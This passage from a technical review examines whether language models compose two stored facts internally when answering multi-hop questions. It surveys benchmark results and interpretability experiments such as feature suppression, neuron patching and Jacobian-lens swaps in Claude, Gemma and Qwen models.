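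Lack of knowledge did not hold the models back. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions, and 96.8% of the combined questions when it could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, it did worse than Opus 4 on two-hop questions.

Surprisingly, adding meaningless text to the prompt raised scores. The headline scores come from prompts that followed the question with a count from 1 to 300. Without the count, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4 scored 17%. The count gives the model more positions at which to compute before answering, though it adds no layers and no information about the question. Scores also changed on a subset with better-known facts, where Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%.

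OpenAI's models have since improved sharply at answering multi-hop questions without written reasoning. Rohan Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026), found GPT-6 Astra much better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol did badly on every problem Subramani selected as especially instructive, while Astra did well on some, passably on others and badly on the rest, so the ability is still uneven, as it was in 2024.

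Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) provide a broader measurement on open models in *ImplicitHop*. They built chains of facts from Wikidata and tested each model only on chains in which it knew every fact, so their score is equivalent to latent composability. With reasoning switched off, recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered between 37% and 64% of two-hop questions from memory, but at most 12% of four-hop questions.

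The same models answered every two-hop question correctly when the prompt stated the facts. In that version, Detkov and colleagues gave the entities invented names and mixed in 16 decoy chains with the same relations, so neither memory nor a plausible guess would help. These models can therefore combine two facts, but they have trouble when both must come from their weights. Models from much smaller training runs have trouble even when the facts are in the prompt. The 8-billion-parameter transformers in *Physics of Language Models* scored about 50% on a question about birth years where guessing would give 33%.

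The scores from memory may still include some direct recall, because ImplicitHop has a looser filter than SOCRATES. It excludes a chain if Wikidata directly links two entities that are not neighbours in the chain, or if one entity's name contains the name of a later one. It doesn't check whether the entities appear together in ordinary text. One of the paper's examples asks for the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. Wikidata has no direct link between the film and 1946, but almost any short biography of Steven Spielberg mentions both.

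## Swapping Texas for another state inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Choosing questions carefully makes shortcuts less likely, but it can't show whether a model takes a shortcut when it could also answer through the bridge. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, as it answered a question with an obvious possible shortcut. The prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", where the bridge is Texas, and the model gave "Austin" a probability of 98%. SOCRATES would probably have excluded this question because many texts mention Dallas and Austin together.

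### From neurons to an attribution graph

An MLP consists of neurons, each of which produces one number, its activation, at every token position. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a list of active neurons hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore traced the computation through a replacement model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method, which goes roughly as follows:

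1. Train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. In place of neurons it has features, 30 million of them for Haiku, of which only a small fraction are active at any position. A feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a word, a place or a topic.
2. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from earlier ones, and the errors the transcoder makes in reproducing the MLPs. With these patterns and errors put back in, the replacement model gives exactly the original output for this prompt.
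3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. The result is an attribution graph, with features as nodes and contributions as edges.
4. Drop the nodes and edges that contribute little, look at the texts on which each remaining feature is most active, and group features that play a similar part.

Grouping features takes judgement. The Texas group contains several features that respond to different Texas-related contexts, none of them specific to Dallas or Austin. Another feature responds to landmarks in central Texas, but Lindsey and colleagues placed it in a group they named "say Austin" because in this prompt it mainly promotes the token "Austin".

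A graph built this way is a hypothesis about Haiku. The transcoder learned to match the MLPs' outputs, but it may compute them by different steps. The errors have no interpretation, and the graph takes the attention patterns as given. Lindsey and colleagues therefore strengthened or weakened groups of features in the original model and compared the results with the graph's predictions. They fixed the groups and their labels before measuring any effects.

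Even then, the procedure guarantees some of the agreement with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues hold the features at set values up to a chosen layer, so the features before that layer respond as the graph predicts whether or not the graph is right. The model's answer can still differ from the prediction, and they treat it as the most important check.

### Suppressing one group at a time

The graph contains both a bridge route and a shortcut. On the bridge route, the Dallas features and, to a lesser extent, features for the word "state" activate the Texas group. The word "capital" activates a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas and "say a capital" groups together raise the logit of Austin, partly through the "say Austin" group. The shortcut is a direct edge from Dallas to "say Austin".

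Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by clamping one group at a time to minus twice its original activation. The table gives the leading answers from the figures in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

| Group suppressed | Leading answers |
|---|---|
| None | Austin 98% |
| Dallas | Albany 34%, Sacramento 33%, Springfield 3% |
| Texas | No token above 11%; Austin 6% |
| "State" | Austin 91% |
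| "Capital" | Texas 66% |
| "Say a capital" | Texas 76%, Houston 3%, Austin 1% |

These results fit the bridge route well. Suppressing Dallas reduced the Texas and "say Austin" groups to zero but left "say a capital" active, so the model still named a state capital, though the wrong one. When either of the capital groups was suppressed, the model mostly answered "Texas". The state alone was evidently not enough to produce Austin, as expected if the second hop combines the state with the relation the question asks about.

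The suppression experiments also give weak evidence of the shortcut. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features, Austin was still the only capital among the leading tokens. When they suppressed the Dallas features, which feed both routes, other capitals replaced Austin. The evidence is weak because Dallas features at a negative strength also push against Austin.

The negative strength matters for the Texas result too, because it does more than remove the bridge. In the invented Lyon example, France supplied 4 units of support for Paris, and the shortcut added 2 in one model and 5 in the other. Removing France left Paris ahead of Madrid, which had 0, in both models. Clamping France at minus twice its strength turns its 4 units into −8, so Paris falls to −6 in the first model and −3 in the second, below Madrid in both. So the fall from 98% to 6% shows that the Texas features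 strongly influence the answer, but it doesn't show that Haiku would have failed without them.

### Five replacements for Texas

Lindsey and colleagues first ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The graph had the same shape, but with California in place of Texas and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas group as before and activated the California features. The model answered "Sacramento". They repeated this with four other places, changing "state" to "province", "country" or "empire" in the source prompt where necessary.

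| City in the source prompt | Features injected | Strength | Answer to the Dallas prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople 93% |

The text still named Dallas, but each time the model gave the answer that the second fact predicts for the new bridge. The Stevie Wonder nudge could not supply this kind of evidence.

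Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the last three needed a stronger injection because they are not US states and fit less naturally into the circuit the prompt had activated. That seems plausible, since one of the features in the "say a capital" group specifically promotes US state capitals. It also means that the second hop works less readily for some places with capitals than for others. At eight times their usual strength, the injected features may also put the model in a state it would never reach on its own.

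One weakness is that each source prompt already asked for the capital that the swap was meant to produce. The answer to the Oakland prompt is "Sacramento", so a feature labelled California could carry some of that answer. Lindsey and colleagues reduced this risk by putting the "say Sacramento" features in a separate group and not injecting them, but the separation depends on their labels. The Gemma experiment with telephone codes dealt with the problem more directly, because its source prompts never asked for a capital. A similar test here could take the California features from a question about the state's governor, for example. Anthropic researchers later made swaps in Claude 4.5 models along directions tied to words, a method that doesn't require grouping features by hand.

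### What the second route does to the claim

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku performs genuine two-step reasoning on this prompt, alongside shortcut reasoning. Because they found both routes in parallel, we can't infer that Haiku needed the two steps to answer "Austin".

The swaps can't show whether Haiku's shortcut is enough to produce Austin, because they were stronger than anything the model would do by itself. In the Lyon example, a swap at normal strength failed to overcome the stronger shortcut. With France at −2× and Spain at 2×, as in the California trial, Paris would score −3 and Madrid 8, so the answer would change even in that model. To test whether the shortcut is enough, one would set the Texas group to zero, leave everything else unchanged and see what the model answers.

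Given the swap results, someone who finds Texas in the hidden states can say that the model worked out the state and that the state influenced the answer. But the model might still have said "Austin" if it had stored the wrong state for Dallas.

### From one prompt to a hundred

The Dallas prompt was also a favourable case. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their examples as proof that a mechanism exists and don't estimate how common it is. Labelling was one obstacle to a larger study. A researcher can take an hour or two to fully annotate one graph, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), which used a language model for the job.

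Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions on the Dallas pattern, 50 with a US state as the bridge and 50 with a country, and ran them on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. For each question, they pruned the attribution graph to roughly the 40 to 80 most influential nodes. GPT-5 mini then described each feature from texts that activate it and sorted the descriptions into groups. It produced a group for the bridge in 97 of the 100 graphs. Patel and colleagues checked the other three by hand and found bridge features that the pipeline had missed in two of them, but none in the third.

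This is a stronger result than a probe reading the bridge in 97 cases, because a feature stays in the pruned graph only if it contributes to the answer in the replacement model. Patel and colleagues then intervened in Gemma itself. Setting the bridge group to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling it raised that probability. Both effects appeared whether or not Gemma had answered the question correctly.

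Zeroing is a milder and more natural test than clamping at minus two, so the drop is better evidence that the bridge at its ordinary strength supports the answer. The direction of the effect doesn't show how often Gemma would still have answered correctly using the shortcut alone. The gains on wrongly answered questions suggest that Gemma sometimes represents the right state or country, but too weakly to produce the capital, in which case a wrong answer doesn't mean that the first hop failed.

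All 100 questions ask for capitals, and every bridge is a state or a country. Models did far better on SOCRATES with countries than with years, so one might expect a bridge group in almost every graph here. The same may not hold for questions about birth years.

*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compared features across several prompts, including the Dallas and Oakland ones. When the city changed, 64% of early-layer features carried over, at an average depth of about layer 6. The features that promote a particular answer were specific to that answer and appeared much later, around layer 16. This fits the idea that the model uses much of the same computation for questions about different cities. However, the comparison only shows which features are active, not what they do.

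The result doesn't seem to depend on transcoders either. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits directly in MLP neurons and found them as sparse as circuits built from learned features. On the same city, state and capital task, small sets of neurons encoded the intermediate steps, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

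### Other neurons can do the same job

Intervening on a group of neurons or features can change the answer even if a smaller or completely different group would have worked as well. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) investigated this after a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company. The demonstration was part of Cammarata's argument, in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that researchers can study a network's own neurons without first separating them into features. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main function.

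The demonstration used a riddle about *The Lion King*. The bridge is Simba, the main character, and the answer is Scar, who killed Simba's father. By Yavuz's account, Goodfire removed 18 "Lion King" neurons identified with an attribution graph, and Qwen3-32B then answered "Simba", with the probability of "Scar" at 24%. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left "Scar" at 91%. Goodfire doesn't explain in its write-up why it chose 18 neurons or how it removed them, and doesn't report the effect of removing only some of them.

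Yavuz couldn't run a model of that size, so he used three small ones, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The test set had 20 two-hop chains, including the Lion King riddle and "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located?" The models answered nearly all the single-fact questions correctly, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. A typical mistake was to give the intermediate entity as the answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set.

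For each chain that a model could answer with a clear enough margin (10 or 11 per model), Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations at the last token with those from the first-hop question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The measure was the margin between the answer and the bridge:

m = logit(Scar) − logit(Simba)

Relative effect = (m before − m after) ÷ m before

An effect above 1 means the model now ranks Simba above its original answer. This happened in 10 of 11 chains for both Qwen and Llama, and in 8 of 10 for Gemma. It never happened with 12 random neurons.

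The experiment doesn't show that the models use Simba to reach Scar, because the copied activations come from a run in which the model is about to say "Simba" and may simply carry that answer. A bridge test would, for example, copy activations that represent Hamlet and check whether the model answers "Claudius", who killed Hamlet's father. Part of the effect was also due to disruption. When Yavuz copied activations from the combined question of a different chain, the margin typically fell by 85% to 92%, even though the matching bridge was absent.

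To find out how much of the group is necessary, Yavuz measured all 4,096 subsets of the twelve neurons. Four neurons were enough to turn Scar into Simba in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. Across the other chains, the smallest sufficient subset had between one and six neurons. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer in 3 of 10 chains for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma, counting only chains where the whole group worked.

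These pairs were more common when the model's initial margin was smaller. They existed in 13 of 15 chains with an initial margin below 4, but in 4 of 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the exact split is weak evidence, but a similar pattern would appear if the neurons' effects simply added up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons moves the margin by 1 unit. If the margin is 1.5, any two neurons will change the answer, and the group can be divided into six separate pairs. If the margin is 6.5, changing the answer takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven chosen from the 12 must overlap. The effects of Yavuz's neurons did roughly add up, so separate subsets needn't be separate mechanisms and may be parts of a single mechanism that provides more support than needed.

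Yavuz ranked the subsets of neurons by their effect on the original question and on a rephrased version, and the two rankings correlated at 0.97 to 0.98. On a different chain, patched from that chain's own first-hop question, the same neurons had relative effects of 0.09 to 0.18, compared with 1.5 to 1.9 on their own chain. They were therefore tied more to the question's content than to its wording, and whatever their role in the *Lion King* question, they do not perform a general second hop that works for any bridge entity.

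### Why random neurons are too weak a control

Yavuz's other experiment shows a problem with removal tests. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capitals, each with two options. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the margin between the options by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the same 12 neurons also reduced the margin on new questions. By the usual standards, they looked like part of the model's knowledge of capitals.

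But replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals, as Yavuz did, had no effect. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so they couldn't have determined which capital the model chose. Zeroing them had removed a constant that the model relies on in this kind of task.

The same doubt applies in principle to the zeroing result of Patel and colleagues, although their groups have labels specific to one state or country. A good check would be to give the Texas question another state's bridge group. Lindsey and colleagues did this with California and Georgia, so their five swaps are more convincing than their suppressions, even though all five use a single prompt.

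It is unclear how well these small neuron counts carry over to larger models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that models recall facts through several paths, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The number of neurons involved also grows with model size. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) describes neurons as sparse units of computation, but *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested that sparsity on 23 open models and found that the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest to keep its predictions almost unchanged.

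## Swapping the unspoken step in Claude 4.5 models

The Dallas swaps used a single prompt, injected features at two to eight times their natural strength, and took those features from prompts whose answer was already the capital the experimenters hoped to see. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues avoided all three problems in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Anthropic's small, medium and large models from late 2025, and made each swap along directions tied to single words. Much of the paper compares these directions with the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists use to explain conscious access, but the two-hop experiments don't depend on it.

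### A direction for each word

The logit lens treats a hidden state from a middle layer as if the remaining layers would leave it unchanged. This often fails in earlier layers, which store information in a different format from the output layer. The Jacobian lens instead replaces the remaining layers with a linear estimate of their average effect.

Let h(t) be the hidden state at position t after some layer, and let z(t′) be the hidden state near the end of the model, at the same or a later position t′. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it gives the change in z(t′) that follows from any small change in h(t). Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

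J = E[∂z(t′) / ∂h(t)], over all texts and all positions t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

W is the output layer's matrix and norm is the rescaling before it, as in the entity recall score. If J were the identity matrix, the second formula would be the logit lens. Each row of W · J is a direction in hidden-state space that corresponds to one token. Moving a hidden state along the row for "spider" makes the model, on average, more likely to output "spider" at that point or later.

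The averaging is important. If a prompt asks how many legs a web-spinning animal has, strengthening the representation of a spider makes "8" more likely, so a Jacobian computed on that prompt alone would link spiders to the number. But few of the 1,000 texts are about counting legs, so the averaging should leave the effect common to many contexts, which is that representing a spider makes the model more likely to mention one.

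An older method, the tuned lens, trains a map at each layer to predict the model's final output, and it tends not to show the intermediate entity. On a question about the colour of an unnamed planet, the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards (on a scale of 0 to 100), while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars", but gave meaningless fragments below layer 58.

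On two-hop questions in general, the Jacobian lens found the bridge only modestly more often than the logit lens, but its advantage was larger for interventions. Removing its direction for the bridge changed the output probabilities about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions, and swaps along its directions succeeded substantially more often.

### Exchanging spider for ant

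The main example is the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The bridge is a spider, which neither the prompt nor the answer mentions, and Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The swap works as follows:

1. Check that "spider" is readable in the middle layers.
2. At every token position, measure how much of the hidden state lies along the "spider" direction and how much along the "ant" direction.
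3. Exchange the two amounts and leave everything else in the hidden state as it was.
4. Let the remaining layers run and record the answer.

In symbols, V is a matrix whose two columns are the directions for "spider" and "ant", and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse:

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The vector c holds the two amounts, and σ exchanges them. The pseudoinverse is necessary because the directions may overlap. Suppose both have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5. If the hidden state contains 5 units of the spider direction and 1 of the ant direction, projecting it onto each direction separately gives 5.5 and 3.5, because each projection also includes half of the other direction's amount. The pseudoinverse recovers 5 and 1.

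After the swap, Sonnet's top answer changes from "8" to "6", the number of legs an ant has. The text still describes an animal that spins webs, and the swap initially leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the bridge. The answer that fitted the replacement ranked first in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With only 50 prompts, the 95% confidence interval is about 40% to 67% for Haiku and 56% to 81% for the other two, so the difference between Haiku and the larger models could be due to chance.

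These rates don't estimate how often the models use composed recall. Spiders, webs and eight legs often appear together in text, so a model could well have a shortcut for the example question. A successful swap shows only that the new bridge outweighed any shortcut. These swaps are stronger evidence than the Dallas swaps because they give the ant only as much strength as the spider had, while the Dallas swaps used several times the usual strength.

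### Could the spider direction already contain the answer?

The swap might change the answer even if the model doesn't use the animal to find it. If the direction for "spider" overlaps with the direction for "8", and the direction for "ant" overlaps with the direction for "6", then exchanging the animals also inserts a little of the new answer.

To test this, Gurnee and colleagues took the prompts on which the swap had succeeded in Sonnet 4.5 and compared swapping the bridges (spider for ant) with swapping the answers (8 for 6) at different depths. If the bridge swap worked only because it also inserted the answer 6, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The bridge swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%. Composed recall predicts this, since the model has to identify the animal before it can look up its number of legs. But a median can't rule out contamination on some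 of the prompts.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, considers a subtler alternative in a set of invited reviews, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model might connect champagne with a general "Frenchness" and, in parallel, work out that the answer should be a capital. Adding the two could give Paris without any step from France to its capital.

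Nanda thinks this is unlikely in Claude. If France and Paris were both expressions of Frenchness, swapping either should work about equally well, but in the middle layers swapping the bridge worked much better. The alternative also seems to fit the spider question poorly. Dogs, cats and horses all have four legs, so their very different representations would have to add up to the same number.

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia also replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using a lens fitted on only 25 short texts. On some prompts, however, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the bridge, so depth doesn't rule out contamination or Frenchness for those prompts.

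Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues bears on the same objection. They took several prompts that name France and ask for different facts about it, and made the same swap of France for China in each. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the new answers as "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". If the swap worked by inserting the answer, the direction for China would have to contain all four answers, and the model would still have to pick the right one for each question. Because these prompts name the country, they test only the second hop.

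The order of steps is also visible in arithmetic. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answered 49. In the Jacobian lens, 21 reached the top rank first, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that each number affected the result at those depths.

### Which part of the bridge drives the answer

The Jacobian lens detects information about a bridge only along directions tied to words, but a hidden state may also contain other information about the bridge. To see how much this other information matters, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each bridge without the lens. For example, they collected prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different questions about it. They averaged the hidden states for these prompts and subtracted the average over all bridges. Because the questions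 differed, the result should not favour any one answer.

They then split this representation into a verbalizable part and a remainder. The verbalizable part was the closest match they could build by adding together 25 Jacobian-lens directions, and it accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance. The table gives the results of swapping each part on 90 two-hop prompts.

| Part swapped | Answer follows the swap |
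|---|---|
| Jacobian-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| Verbalizable part | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the verbalizable part held fixed | 6% |

Swapping only the verbalizable part worked as well as the original swap, even though that part was small. Swapping the much larger remainder changed fewer than half as many answers. When the experimenters stopped the bridge's word directions from changing in response to this second swap, its success rate fell from 28% to 6%. Most of the remainder's effect was therefore indirect, in Pearl's terms. Later layers converted it into the verbalizable form, which then changed the answer.

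Part of the difference between 61% and 28% arises because the lens is designed to find directions that affect the model's output. The 6% is also not a clean measure of the remainder's own influence, because holding the verbalizable part fixed keeps the original bridge in place, and the remainder has to outweigh that bridge to change the top answer.

A probe trained to recognise China could therefore do well by reading the remainder, which holds most of the variance but has comparatively little effect on the answer.

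### Removing the ten strongest directions

Gurnee and colleagues also ran a broad ablation on Sonnet 4.5. At every position, across a range of layers, they removed the hidden state's components along its ten most active Jacobian-lens directions. They left alone the directions for the unmodified model's ten most likely output tokens, to avoid simply deleting the answer. The ablation had light, medium and heavy versions, which covered different ranges of layers.

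Without ablation, Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly all the two-hop questions correctly. Ablation reduced its accuracy significantly, and heavy ablation brought it close to zero. But even under heavy ablation, the model classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice exam questions and found answers in a passage about as well as usual. Its accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results from the text.

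But the experiment removed much more than the bridge. The ten directions differ from one position and layer to the next, and may include the relation that the question asks about. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, applied the Jacobian lens to the open model Gemma 3 4B with a similar prompt, "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" was the top word in layers 22 to 24, and by layer 25 the top words were body parts such as "legs" and "claws". Removing the ten strongest directions near these layers could erase both the animal and the property that the second hop has to look up.

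The results on other tasks support this concern. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that often need only one fact, fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. If the ablation damages recall of single facts, it should also lower accuracy on two-hop questions, even if it doesn't harm the bridge.

The ablation may also remove too little of the bridge. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that around 25 Jacobian-lens directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, so ablating ten leaves many in place. Nanda adds that each direction is a noisy approximation, so deleting it removes only a fraction of the concept.

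A more specific test would remove only "spider", check whether the model still answers "8", and compare the result with removing another animal. Gurnee and colleagues removed single bridge directions when comparing the lenses, but they measured the shift in the output probabilities. That shift shows that the direction affects the output, but not whether the model still answers correctly without it.

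### A language that is readable in four tasks and used in two

The passage-language experiment gives clearer evidence that a model can represent something readable without using it for the task. Each prompt contained a short passage in a language that the text never named. Gurnee and colleagues set four kinds of task and, in each, swapped the language's name for another in the hidden states across the question's tokens. The table shows the results for a Spanish passage, with "Spanish" swapped for "French".

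| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Report: name the language | Spanish | French |
| Inference: name a famous author in this language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Inference: give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Inference: give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continuation: carry on the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Anomaly detection: does the passage switch languages partway? | Yes | Yes |

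For the last task, the experimenters had inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage. Sonnet 4.5 still noticed it after the swap.

Across eight passages, the name of the language was readable at similar rates in all four kinds of task. After the swap, the model's reports and inferences matched the new language on essentially every trial, while continuation and anomaly detection hardly changed. The inference questions are two-hop questions because the model has to go from the passage to Spanish, then from Spanish to an author, a greeting or a currency. So the model used the bridge to answer those questions but apparently not to continue the text, although the bridge was readable in both cases.

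The comparison is convincing because it includes a positive control. Swapping in the "French" direction leaves the continuation in Spanish, but the same direction produces "Victor Hugo" when the question changes, so a bad direction can't explain why the Spanish continuation is unchanged. In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, whether a country that can be read from the hidden states affects the answer depends on its token position.

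The experiment doesn't rule out that continuation uses a verbalizable representation of Spanish. The swap covered only the question, so the model could still get the language from the unedited passage. Every Spanish word in that passage is a cue to write more Spanish, and a model hardly needs to retrieve the language's name to follow it.

In a second experiment, by contrast, the model used information that the lens couldn't read. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of roughly equal length, it broke its own lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. But no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. The same swap did change the model's answers to direct questions about the length. Its answer changed from "46" to "65" when asked for the number,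 and from "F" to "S" when asked for the number's first letter. The results were similar across eleven passages.

The first-letter question is also a two-hop question, with the line length as its bridge, and the model answered it using a verbalizable number. For continuation, the model relied on the length in some other form. The failed swap in continuation doesn't show that the model ignored the length, because there was almost nothing along the number directions to swap.

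The layer also matters. In another test, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet sentences that implied a concept, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and asked it to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the direction for France from the earlier middle layers barely affected the first task, but made the model about five times as likely to name France when it should have avoided it. Across 63 such items, the representation at this depth mattered for avoiding the concept but was not needed for naming it. The model may still be able to name France because it recovers the country from other traces, which could also explain why an ablation leaves a two-hop answer unchanged.

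### What a failed swap can mean

On Sonnet and Opus, 30% of the two-hop swaps failed to make the new answer the top-ranked one. The broader test that included France and China suggests that many of these failures occurred because the swap works poorly for some categories, rather than because the models used shortcuts. That test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions per category and 12 swaps per question. The swap succeeded in 76 of the 192 trials, including 42 of 48 for countries and none of 48 for numbers.

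Failures were concentrated where the original concept was only weakly present along its Jacobian-lens direction before the swap. Gurnee and colleagues measured this "loading" as the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the direction. It was highest for countries and lowest for numbers. Loading matters partly for a mechanical reason, which the invented figures below illustrate.

| | Spider strongly present | Spider weakly present |
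|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | Spider 5, ant 1 | Spider 1.5, ant 1 |
| After the swap | Spider 1, ant 5 | Spider 1, ant 1.5 |
| After a swap of double strength | Spider −3, ant 9 | Spider 0.5, ant 2 |

In the second column, an ordinary swap changes each amount by only half a unit, which may be too little to change the answer even if the model uses the bridge. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the number of successes from 76 to 101. When an ordinary swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, but the new answer often appeared further down its ranking. Both results suggest that many failed swaps moved the model toward the new answer, but not far enough. But they don't exclude a shortcut, because a stronger swap would also help to overcome one.

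The loading may be weak because the model isn't using the concept, or because it represents the concept along a direction that the lens misses. Gurnee and colleagues leave both possibilities open for numbers. The line-length experiment shows that Sonnet can use numbers along these directions when a task requires it, so the zero successes out of 48 don't reflect a general inability. They resemble the low SOCRATES scores for years, although a failed swap is not the same as a wrong answer.

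When a bridge's name is longer than one token, a swap can fail because the direction is imperfect, which can make it look as if the model took a shortcut. The Jacobian lens has a direction for "tch" but not for "Tchaikovsky". One question identified Tchaikovsky only by two of his ballets and asked for his nationality. The model answered "Russian", and swapping the directions for "tch" and "beeth" didn't change the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then estimated a direction for each full name from passages where that name would naturally come next. Swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven along these directions changed the answer to "German", and the reverse swap worked on a question about Beethoven.

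The same pattern held across 112 swaps. Swaps along Jacobian-lens directions worked much less often when the bridge's name had several tokens, while swaps along the new directions worked about equally well for short and long names. The 50 prompts in the main test all had single-token bridges, so long names can't explain the 30% that failed. But even a direction for a single word can miss much of what the model represents about the bridge.

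### Flags, countries and capitals

The direction for a single word can miss much of a model's representation of an entity. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* applied a version of the Jacobian lens to Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that takes images as well as text. Shown a Canadian flag and asked for the country's capital, the model answered "Ottawa". Swapping only the directions for "Canada" and "Australia" changed the model's answer when it was asked which country the flag represented, but not when it was asked for the capital. A broader replacement, using 25 directions for each country, changed the capital to "Canberra".

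The method chose these directions by how well they reconstructed what was distinctive about the hidden state for each flag. The set for Canada included "maple" as well as "Canada" and "Canadian". Across 50 flags, swapping as few as five of these directions per country redirected nearly every capital answer. Swapping about eight directions based only on forms of the country's name redirected fewer than half. So a failed swap using only the name would have been weak evidence that the model takes a shortcut from the flag to Ottawa.

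The contamination objection applies more strongly to the broader replacement, though. Its new values came from a run in which the model saw the Australian flag and was also answering the capital question, so the copied state may already have contained "Canberra". The experimenters excluded the names of capitals when choosing directions, but other directions could still carry some of the answer. Comparing the depths at which country swaps and capital swaps take effect, as in the Claude experiments, would help test for this too.

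The study's 40 multi-hop cases asked for a fact about a country's capital, such as its river, main railway station or airport code. In one case, replacing the components for Canada with those for Greece changed "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". This is weaker evidence of a change to an unspoken step, because the model wrote the capital before the region and could have read it back from its own text.

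In another case, replacing Denmark with Jamaica changed the airport code from Copenhagen's "CPH" to Singapore's "SIN" instead of Kingston's "KIN". An experimenter who counted only whether the answer changed would have recorded this failure as evidence that the model uses the bridge entity.

Replacing the capital's components along with the country's redirected more answers. This is weak evidence for a chain, because replacing more of the hidden state would probably redirect more answers anyway, and replacing all of it redirected the answer every time.

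*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* also includes a removal test that targets the country and is much narrower than the broad ablation in Sonnet 4.5. The experimenters replaced the country's components with those from a run in which the model saw a plain grey image instead of a flag. They also inserted the country's components into the grey-image run to see whether this restored the right capital. With 35 directions, the insertion restored about 85% of the answers. But in only 15% of cases, inserting the components restored the answer and removing them destroyed it.

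For most flags, a representation of the country was enough to produce the capital, but removing it didn't stop the model from answering correctly. The invented Lyon example has the same pattern, because the bridge could drive the answer but the shortcut could also produce it alone. The removal test can't show whether Qwen3-VL-8B has a shortcut from the flag to the capital or holds other traces of the country outside the chosen directions, from which later layers can recover the country.

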